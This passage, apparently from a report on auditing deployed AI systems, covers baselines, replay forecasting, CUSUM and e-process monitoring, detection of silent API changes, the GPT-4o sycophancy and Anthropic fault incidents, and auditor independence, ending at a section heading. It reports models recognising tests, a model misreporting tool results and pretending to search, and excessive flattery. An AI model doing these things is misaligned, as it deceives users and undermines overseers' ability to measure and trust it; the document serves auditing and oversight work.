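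*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models distinguished tests from real use less clearly in a more varied collection of 413 test records and 333 records of real use. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest, so models released since then may do better.

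Asking a model directly may make it suspicious, and Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly. Researchers can avoid both problems by examining a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on these activations could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This method requires white-box access, which most outside auditors do not have.

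A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognition and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially. An auditor therefore has to measure both the model's ability to recognise a test and its behaviour in realistic conditions.

Logged conversations largely avoid the problem, because the model was answering real users. An auditor who needs new answers can reuse real prompts. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, for each of three models. Their estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ChatGPT were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. An auditor without access to the logs could use WildChat to roughly estimate how often a chatbot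 fails, but Williams and colleagues did not test whether public conversations work as well for agents.

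## Building a baseline from past behaviour

An auditor who finds that the assistant failed 1,000 times in March cannot tell from that number whether the assistant is getting better or worse. The auditor has to compare March with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether March looks good or bad.

### What each baseline can reveal

The developer's pre-release test results are usually the first baseline available. An auditor can use them to check whether the system behaves in real use as the developer predicted. The comparison is often unfair because developers fill safety tests with difficult prompts, so a lower failure rate after release doesn't show that the system became safer. For example, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of those on sexual content, but Williams and colleagues found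 such failures in only 0.11% of its replies in ChatGPT.

Tests can also miss a deterioration. OpenAI's test for extremist content recorded no failures for either GPT-5.2 or its successor, GPT-5.4, yet the rate of such failures in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

To judge an update, an auditor can compare the new version of the model with the previous one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes this comparison using a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio shows the direction of change, but not whether either model is acceptable. A developer that compares each version only with the last one can also miss a long decline. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate by 10%, each increase looks small, but the final rate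 is about 2.6 times the original.

A moving window compares each week or month with the period just before it. It reveals sudden changes, such as those from a faulty update, and adjusts to ordinary changes in how people use the system. However, it can hide slow deterioration, because the baseline worsens too. Suppose the assistant's failures rise by 5% every month, and the auditor investigates any month that is more than 20% above the average of the previous three. Each month is only about 10% above that average, so the auditor never investigates, although failures grow from 1,000 a month to about 1,800 within a year. The auditor would notice the rise by also comparing each month with the same month a year earlier.

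A one-week baseline is usually too short. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Part of that weekly variation may come from updates OpenAI made to the system prompt and other settings.

When auditors repeat a fixed set of prompts on a schedule, a change in the answers beyond normal variation must come from the system. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, found by querying 189 model services from 10 companies every hour for more than four months. Two of the companies said they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes using the same prompts for every service and keeping them after a service changes, so that old and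 new results stay comparable.

Fixed prompts gradually stop resembling what people ask. Old WildChat conversations still give a rough estimate of how often a chatbot fails. But in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors in these estimates were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure associated with agents. About two-thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, so they provide little evidence about long agent runs.

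Prompts can also leak into training data, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known security flaws. Because the test might have leaked, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new one to provide a fresh baseline. An auditor who replaces old prompts should likewise run one version of the system on both sets.

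An auditor can compare a system with similar ones to find out whether a problem is specific to one product. If four assistants start giving wrong doses more often in the same month, the cause is probably something they share, such as a new medicine that none of them has information about. But if all four have always given wrong doses equally often, the comparison will make a dangerous rate look normal.

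Companies also disagree about what counts as a failure. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts. They used an OpenAI model to judge which replies were misaligned, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with an older OpenAI model reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but this check could not reveal a preference that both judges share.

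### Separating a change in the model from a change in its use

Vadlamani and colleagues warn that an overall failure rate needs careful handling when some tasks are more prone to failure than others. Suppose an AI system answers only coding and medical questions, and fails on 0.1% of the coding questions and 1% of the medical ones. Last year 90% of the questions were about coding, and this year 70% are:

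```
last year:  0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.19%
this year:  0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 1% = 0.37%
```

The overall rate has almost doubled, although the model is exactly as reliable as before on both kinds of question. To remove the effect of the changed mix, the auditor applies this year's failure rates to last year's mix, a method called standardisation:

```
standardised rate = sum over groups of (share in old mix × current failure rate)
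                  = 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.19%
```

The standardised rate has not moved, so the whole increase came from the change in use.

Standardisation can also reveal a deterioration that is not visible in the overall rate. Suppose the failure rate on medical questions doubles to 2%, but their share of all questions falls to 3%. The overall rate falls from 0.19% to about 0.16%, while the standardised rate rises to 0.29%.

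If the model and the mix of questions both change, the measured effect of the model's change depends partly on which mix the auditor uses. Suppose the medical failure rate rises from 1% to 1.2% while medical questions grow from 10% to 30% of the total. The worse answers add 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate under the old mix and 0.06 points under the new one. The auditor should either choose the mix in advance or report both figures.

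The raw rate still belongs in the audit report, because it describes what happened to users. In 10 million questions, a rate of 0.37% means 37,000 failures instead of 19,000. The developer may also be responsible for the change in use, for example if it advertised the system to patients.

Standardisation works only as well as the groups the auditor chooses. If all medical questions form one group and people who used to ask about colds start asking about children's doses, the group's failure rate may rise even though the model is the same. Standardisation also leaves out failures in completely new uses. If the developer adds legal advice this year, legal questions had no share in last year's mix, so their failures don't affect the standardised rate and the auditor has to report them separately.

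### Replaying past conversations through a new version

Another way to hold use constant is to give a new model the conversations that people had with the old one. Williams and colleagues tested this at OpenAI, in a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model.
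2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an AI judge check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Auditors have to remove the later messages because they may not fit the new model's reply. Suppose a parent asked about a painkiller, the old model asked how old the child was, and the parent answered "four". If the new model gives a dose without asking the child's age, the answer "four" no longer makes sense. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that the assistant's answer can prompt what the user writes next.

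Changing one answer can also alter the model's later answers. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 237 conversations with simulated users in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and replayed the same user messages. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result. They limit their conclusions to the recorded messages, since a user who received a different reply might have written something else.

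Stopping after one reply avoids the mismatch, but the new model still continues a conversation that the old one began. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe this as a source of bias in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They rewrote the chatbot's side of five long role-play conversations to make it better or worse, then had four models continue each version. The better histories raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. A new model may therefore score slightly higher in a replay if its predecessor's replies were good.

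A simulated user could continue the conversation instead. Zhu and colleagues trained simulators on about 1,000 messages from each of five people, and a judge asked to pick the human message from a pair chose the simulated one 56% of the time. Collecting that many messages from every type of user would be difficult and may not be necessary. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

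The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The table shows five of these forecasts, including some of the most and least accurate, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
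| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misreporting or inventing a tool's results. The replay predicted that this would become three times as common, and an auditor who expected GPT-5.2's rate to continue would have missed the increase. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay's forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low.

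The replay gave a closer prediction than GPT-5.2's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. It did better when the change was large, and was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For changes of that size in disallowed content across three model releases, the replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the Challenging Prompts tests did so in 7.

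OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times worse. It adds that the method, as tested, cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

To find the source of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and prompts were the same, so any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay set-up or chance. The set-up explained most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An auditor should ask for the same check before relying on a developer's replay.

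Agents are harder to replay because they work with files and websites that have since changed, and rerunning a payment could move real money. For about 120,000 coding runs by its own staff, OpenAI used a second model to simulate the agent's tools. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool results. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

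### Keeping the comparison fair

Auditors should record the baseline, the period to examine and the size of change that will count as important before they look at the new data. Otherwise, they can pick whichever baseline supports the conclusion they prefer. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and specified that they would measure the period from 7 to 21 days afterwards. They later improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

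The operator also needs to keep the raw cases, since a summary figure may be wrong. After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 was about 20% higher than the correct figure, but would have looked like a fourfold increase over the wrong one. The correction also changed the replay's average performance from slightly better than the previous version's rate to slightly worse. An outside auditor given only the 74 figure could not have found the mistake.

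To explain a change in behaviour, the auditor needs the dates and versions of the model and everything around it, including the system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. An auditor who knew only the model's version could have mistaken the effects of a new prompt for a change in the model.

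Changing the reviewer can be just as misleading. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 failures in both March and April. In March the operator uses a reviewer that catches 60% of failures, and in April it switches to one that catches 90%. The count rises from 600 to 900, although the assistant is no worse. If the new reviewer also checks the March conversations, it will find about 900 failures in each month. OpenAI did something similar when it recalculated GPT-5's old test results after changing its graders.

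The auditor can re-judge old cases only if the operator has kept the full text, and keeping it can conflict with users' right to have their conversations deleted. Where the law permits, the operator could remove personal details and keep a random sample of each month's conversations, plus extra cases from rare but serious uses.

### Baselines supplied by the audited company

Companies often supply the baseline themselves, and the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms rely on this. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the company must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, along with "all present and historical measurements". Under Article 10, the auditor must base the audit criteria on this information. Before starting any audit procedures, the auditor must also set a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would affect the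 conclusion. The audit report must describe these choices and any later changes to the method.

The European Commission links this rule to the company's existing duties. The Digital Services Act already requires the company's compliance staff to monitor whether it meets its obligations, so the auditor can start from the controls and benchmarks they use. There is also a practical case for the rule, because nobody can measure a legal requirement like "appropriate and proportionate" protection of children until someone chooses an indicator, and the company may be the only party that measured anything the previous year.

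The objection is that the company can choose a benchmark that is easy to meet. Suppose a platform covered by the rules includes the assistant, and the company sets a benchmark that allows one wrong dose in every 2,000 conversations. The assistant currently gives one in every 10,000, so wrong doses could rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a month before the company missed the benchmark. If the auditor considers the benchmark too weak but finds that the company met it, the Commission's introductory text prescribes a conclusion of "positive with comments", so the company still passes, with the criticism included in the report.

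A company can also choose the measure on which it does best. In the COMPAS dispute, the critics and the developer were each right under their own definition of fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues add that companies can engineer their results on a known benchmark. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road.

The regulation gives auditors some ways to resist. The company may not influence the audit method, and the auditor must test the company's internal controls instead of just accepting their results. An auditor who reasonably doubts the company's information must adapt the method to get the evidence it needs. When auditing measures against systemic risks, the auditor must also compare how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced the measure. When first analysing audit risks, the auditor must consider relevant published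 audits of similar services.

None of these rules clearly allows the auditor to fail a company that meets a weak benchmark. Criteria "defined on the basis of" the company's information need not match its benchmarks, so an auditor could argue for a stricter test, but the passage on "positive with comments" suggests otherwise. The auditor can at least recalculate a few past measurements from the original cases. It can also publish the actual failure rate next to the benchmark, so that readers can see how much worse the system could have performed and still passed.

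## Detecting a change in behaviour over time

Failure counts vary by chance, so even an auditor with a good baseline has to decide how large a rise to investigate. With any detection method, investigating smaller rises wastes more time on false alarms, but waiting for stronger evidence leaves users exposed to a real fault for longer.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a week and find an average of 10 in which the assistant cited a source that does not exist. An update then raises the average to 15.

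A control chart plots each week's count against a limit, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the baseline. A count of uncommon events that averages 10 has a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.16, so the limit is about 19.5. If the count then rises to exactly 15 every week, the chart never raises an alarm.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses from week to week. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places the monitoring of language models in this tradition, which it traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The rule is:

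```
S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)      alarm when S_t > h
```

Here x_t is the count in week t, k is an allowance subtracted each week, and h is the alarm threshold. The auditor sets k at 12.5, halfway between the normal count and the count worth detecting, and h at 10. In a normal week the count is below k, so the sum falls back towards zero. If the count is exactly 15 every week, the sum runs 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5, and the alarm comes in the fifth week.

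Real counts vary around 15, so the chart would eventually raise an alarm too. The table gives approximate averages, assuming the counts vary only by chance.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, limit 19.5 | 5½ years | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 10 | 8 years | 5 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 10 months | 3 weeks |

CUSUM with h = 10 is better than the chart on both measures for this small, lasting rise, though the chart is better at catching a brief jump. A single week with 21 failures crosses the chart's limit but raises the CUSUM from zero to only 8.5, below the threshold of 10.

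These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the normal count is really 11, CUSUM with h = 10 gives a false alarm about every year and a half instead of every eight years. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical methods often need to know how the data behaved before the change, or assume that it followed a simple pattern, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI.

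Neither rule works well on a small sample when failures are rare. The assistant gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so auditors reviewing 1,000 conversations a week would find one every ten weeks on average. If wrong doses became 50% more common, the CUSUM would take roughly nine years to detect the increase.

Flags from the automated monitor described earlier can give a much earlier warning. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it flags about 10,900 conversations a month. A 50% rise in wrong doses would add about 450 flags, enough to cross a three-sigma limit of about 11,200 within a month. A tiny drop in the monitor's specificity would have the same effect, so people would still have to read some of the flagged conversations to find the cause.

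### Why repeated significance tests mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time an auditor runs it. If the system's behaviour doesn't change, an auditor who runs the test every week on new data has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing on a rolling window, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The tests used simulated streams of 1,200 scored answers, in which an AI judge was itself being monitored for changes. When nothing had changed, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

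An e-process avoids the problem by keeping a running score of the evidence. The score is like the money held by someone betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that raising an alarm when the score reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, however often anyone looks.

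For the invented sources, the auditor can bet on a rise from 10 to 15:

```
E_t = E_(t−1) × 1.5^(x_t) × e^(−5)
```

A week with 10 failures multiplies the stake by about 0.39, and a week with 15 multiplies it by about 2.95. If every week from the start has 15 failures, the stake reaches 25.7 in the third week and the auditor can raise an alarm.

A late change takes longer to detect because the bettor has been losing until then. After ten weeks at 10 failures a week, the stake has shrunk to about 0.00008 and would need another 12 weeks at 15 failures a week to pass 20. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its sum fall below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An auditor who wants to keep the guarantee can reserve part of the stake for bets that start later.

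In Li's tests, the e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams, below the permitted 10%. It detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in 97% of streams from one dataset and 83% from the other. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms similarly low but detected the switch in only 8% and 40% of streams. Li designed the e-process and compared the methods on only one kind of data, so these results do not show that CUSUM is generally worse.

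### Many measures and late verdicts

Auditors usually watch for more than one kind of failure. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the measures. Each e-process must then reach 400 instead of 20, so the auditor in the example would wait until the sixth week instead of the third.

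Using fewer measures can make a monitor miss a change. Li simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a strong AI judge checked 30% of the answers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* warns that any set of measures fixed in advance can leave out the behaviour that changes, so even a long list can miss it.

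Verdicts may also arrive late. If pharmacists take three weeks to judge the assistant's medical answers, every alarm based on their verdicts is delayed by three weeks. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that in some deployed systems the correct answers never become available.

An AI judge can score every answer at once, with a small number of human verdicts to correct its errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this approach on question answering, with false alarms limited to 15%. The error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, more than 200 steps later. Another method was only slightly slower, raising an alarm at about step 530.

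The judge may change too, which makes it hard to tell whether an alarm comes from a change in the system or in the judge. Li uses 200 answers that people have already scored, called anchors. The current judge rescores one anchor after every few new answers. The anchors never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this by telling the judge to score more strictly, which made the system look worse. With the most cautious settings, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other. With only 50 anchors, rescored less often, it usually attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system. An auditor who saves money on anchors could therefore accuse a developer of a decline that never happened.

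### The dispute over GPT-4

An outside auditor with black-box access can only send questions to the model, usually through its API. The best-known early study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

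In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the many readers who had concluded from the study that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The programming test had also penalised the June version for adding text around its code, without checking whether the code was correct.

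Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the 84% and 51% come from that revised test. The March version classified about 70% of the composites correctly. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but they had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew from all composites in its range, many of which are even and therefore easy to classify. Both sides agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but the results do not establish that it lost an ability.

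Answers can also vary without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues asked the same versions the same questions again and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference between two dates is weak evidence of a change in behaviour unless it is larger than this variation.

### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

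Two-sample tests check whether two sets of answers could have come from an unchanged model. In a permutation test, which is one common version, the auditor sends the same prompts at two times, for example in March and April, and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. A program then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the distance again, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits are at least as far apart as the real sets, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *You've Changed* (2025) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

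*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitor that combines a permutation test with e-values, the building blocks of an e-process. Each check takes 800 short requests. In controlled trials with hourly checks, the monitor detected changes of model, version, numerical precision and serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness of the answers. It reported no other changes during these trials, but this is little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms over months of use. In live monitoring, it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

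Tests need far fewer requests if the API returns log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x" once an hour and compares the average log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1 prices this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, only 23% of the endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the log probabilities the method needs.

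*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. B3IT looks for short prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two words. A slight change to the model can shift these odds enough that one of the words disappears from the answers. Hourly checks with five such prompts, each sent three times, would cost about $2.20 a year. At that cost, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the next-best text-only method. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 live endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model.

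The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, so an auditor cannot predict it from an AUROC. Frequent checks need a very strict threshold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* collected almost 43 years of hourly data in total across its endpoints, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 3,750 false alarms. It therefore required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, which left the 37 suspected changes mentioned earlier, none of them confirmed.

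Honest companies also run the same model on different hardware and with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting model substitution, warns that comparing a service with a single reference copy can make these choices look like fraud. It requires a valid test to flag each honest endpoint no more than 10% of the time. Even that rate may be too high to justify an accusation. If 5 of 100 companies secretly substitute a cheaper model, a test that catches all 5 but has a 10% false-alarm rate would also flag nine or ten honest companies.

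Even a correct alarm shows only that the answers changed, not that they became worse. A change can still matter legally. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced update, a company's customers may no longer be using the model described in its compliance documents. An auditor who detects the change can ask whether the old test results still apply.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

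In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users found that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

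The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, OpenAI had recognised the problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

A control chart or an e-process that tracked user approval would not have helped, because flattery can make users happier with the answers. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem. Outsiders might have been able to detect that the model had changed with a two-sample test, which would have been useful because OpenAI had not proactively announced the update. Somebody had to read the answers or measure sycophancy directly to learn that the change was harmful.

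### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case with much longer delays, involving three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change made the first fault much worse, and in its peak hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

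Users began complaining in early August. Some later faults were easy to see, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary feedback, and did not start investigating until late August, about three weeks after the first fault. It began fixing the faults on 2 September.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The complaints were confusing because some users had severe problems while others noticed nothing. This was partly because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

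An average would have hidden the first fault. Suppose Claude normally failed on 1% of requests and that rate doubled on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, a weekly sample of 1,000 would contain 10.08 failures on average instead of 10. Even with 16% affected, it would contain only 11.6, which is below the CUSUM's allowance of 12.5. Tracking each group of servers separately would have made the difference much clearer, if the log recorded which server answered. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

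A similar problem arose in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users reported that the tool seemed less intelligent and more forgetful, and Fortune (2026) quotes an AMD executive who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce them at first. A broader set of tests later showed that one change, an instruction to write shorter answers, had lowered scores by 3%.

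Anthropic reversed the last change on 20 April, almost seven weeks after the first change. Outside tests of the model's API would not have detected any of the three, because they were all in products built on top of the model. An auditor has to test the product people use as well as the model behind it.

### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm is a reason to investigate. The auditor first has to rule out a change in the reviewers, the log or the mix of questions people ask. For a CUSUM alarm, the last week in which the sum was zero gives a rough date for the change, and the auditor can compare that date with the developer's record of updates.

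The auditor then needs fresh cases, because the data that triggered an alarm usually exaggerates the problem. If invented sources average 15 a week, the control chart raises an alarm only in weeks when the count happens to reach 20 or more. The average count in those weeks is about 22, so an auditor who reported it would put the failure rate at 2.2% instead of 1.5%. A new random sample removes this bias, while flagged cases can help explain the cause.

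Auditors also have to compare the result with a standard. Suppose the company's policy allows invented sources in at most 1.2% of conversations. A rise from 0.5% to 1% would trigger an alarm even though both rates are within the policy. A steady rate of 2% would breach the policy, but it would not trigger an alarm because the rate hasn't changed.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". The auditor writes each requirement as a measurable limit, estimates the risk that the system exceeds it, and acts when that risk becomes too high. If the limit is a 1.2% failure rate, the auditor checks whether the current rate is above it, and last year's rate matters less.

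Showing that a company broke its policy usually takes more evidence than raising an alarm. If a fresh sample of 1,000 conversations contains 15 invented sources, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.5%, so the auditor cannot conclude that the company broke its policy. If a sample of 10,000 contains 150, the range narrows to 1.3% to 1.8%, and the auditor can report a breach.

Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and they acknowledge that trusted definitions of safety are still lacking. The GPT-4o case shows how hard this step can be. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test to measure it and had set no limit on it. An auditor could have quoted the rule and shown examples of flattery, but would have had to define a measure and a limit before reporting how far the model had exceeded that limit.

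## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor who has defined a measure and found a breach still has to be free to report it. Suppose an auditor finds that the assistant gives wrong doses more often than the company's policy allows. If the developer wants to keep that out of the public report, it may be able to use any of six powers:

- Appointment: it can pick an auditor known for lenient reports.
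- Payment: it can offer a fee too small to cover the reading, or hint at more work after a good result.
- Dismissal: it can end the contract or decline to renew it.
- Scope: it can commission an audit of politeness and leave out medical advice.
- Evidence: it can supply an incomplete log, or one that it has edited.
- Publication: it can delay the report or release only the favourable parts.

Taking away one of these powers may achieve little if the developer keeps the others. An auditor appointed by a regulator can't warn parents about wrong doses if the developer decides what to publish.

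HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, kept several of these powers when it hired the consulting company ORCAA. According to *Outsider Oversight*, HireVue controlled the scope of the audit, which covered the documents for just one of its assessments and included no independent test of its data or models. HireVue also handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask.

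### Grading independence on three axes

Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technical components | Source of evidence |
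|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the model's provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | Another company's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed records, with a Merkle root held by an outsider |
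| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate path to the data | Records made in an environment that can prove which program ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a company seeking an undeserved good verdict needs only one weak point. For example, if a regulator appoints and pays the assistant's auditor, the auditor earns a 3 for control. But if the auditor judges the conversations with the same model that wrote them and relies on the assistant's own summary of the month, it gets 0 for the other two grades and 0 overall.

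A company that will not disclose its system's components can score at most 1 on the second axis. Whatever the grades, the verdict must come from a named person who has the authority to withhold it.

The overall grade can hide large differences between audits. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 caught anywhere from none to 52% of the faults hardest for them to detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades. No axis directly covers scope or publication, so an auditor could score 3 on every axis and still have no right to publish.

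### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

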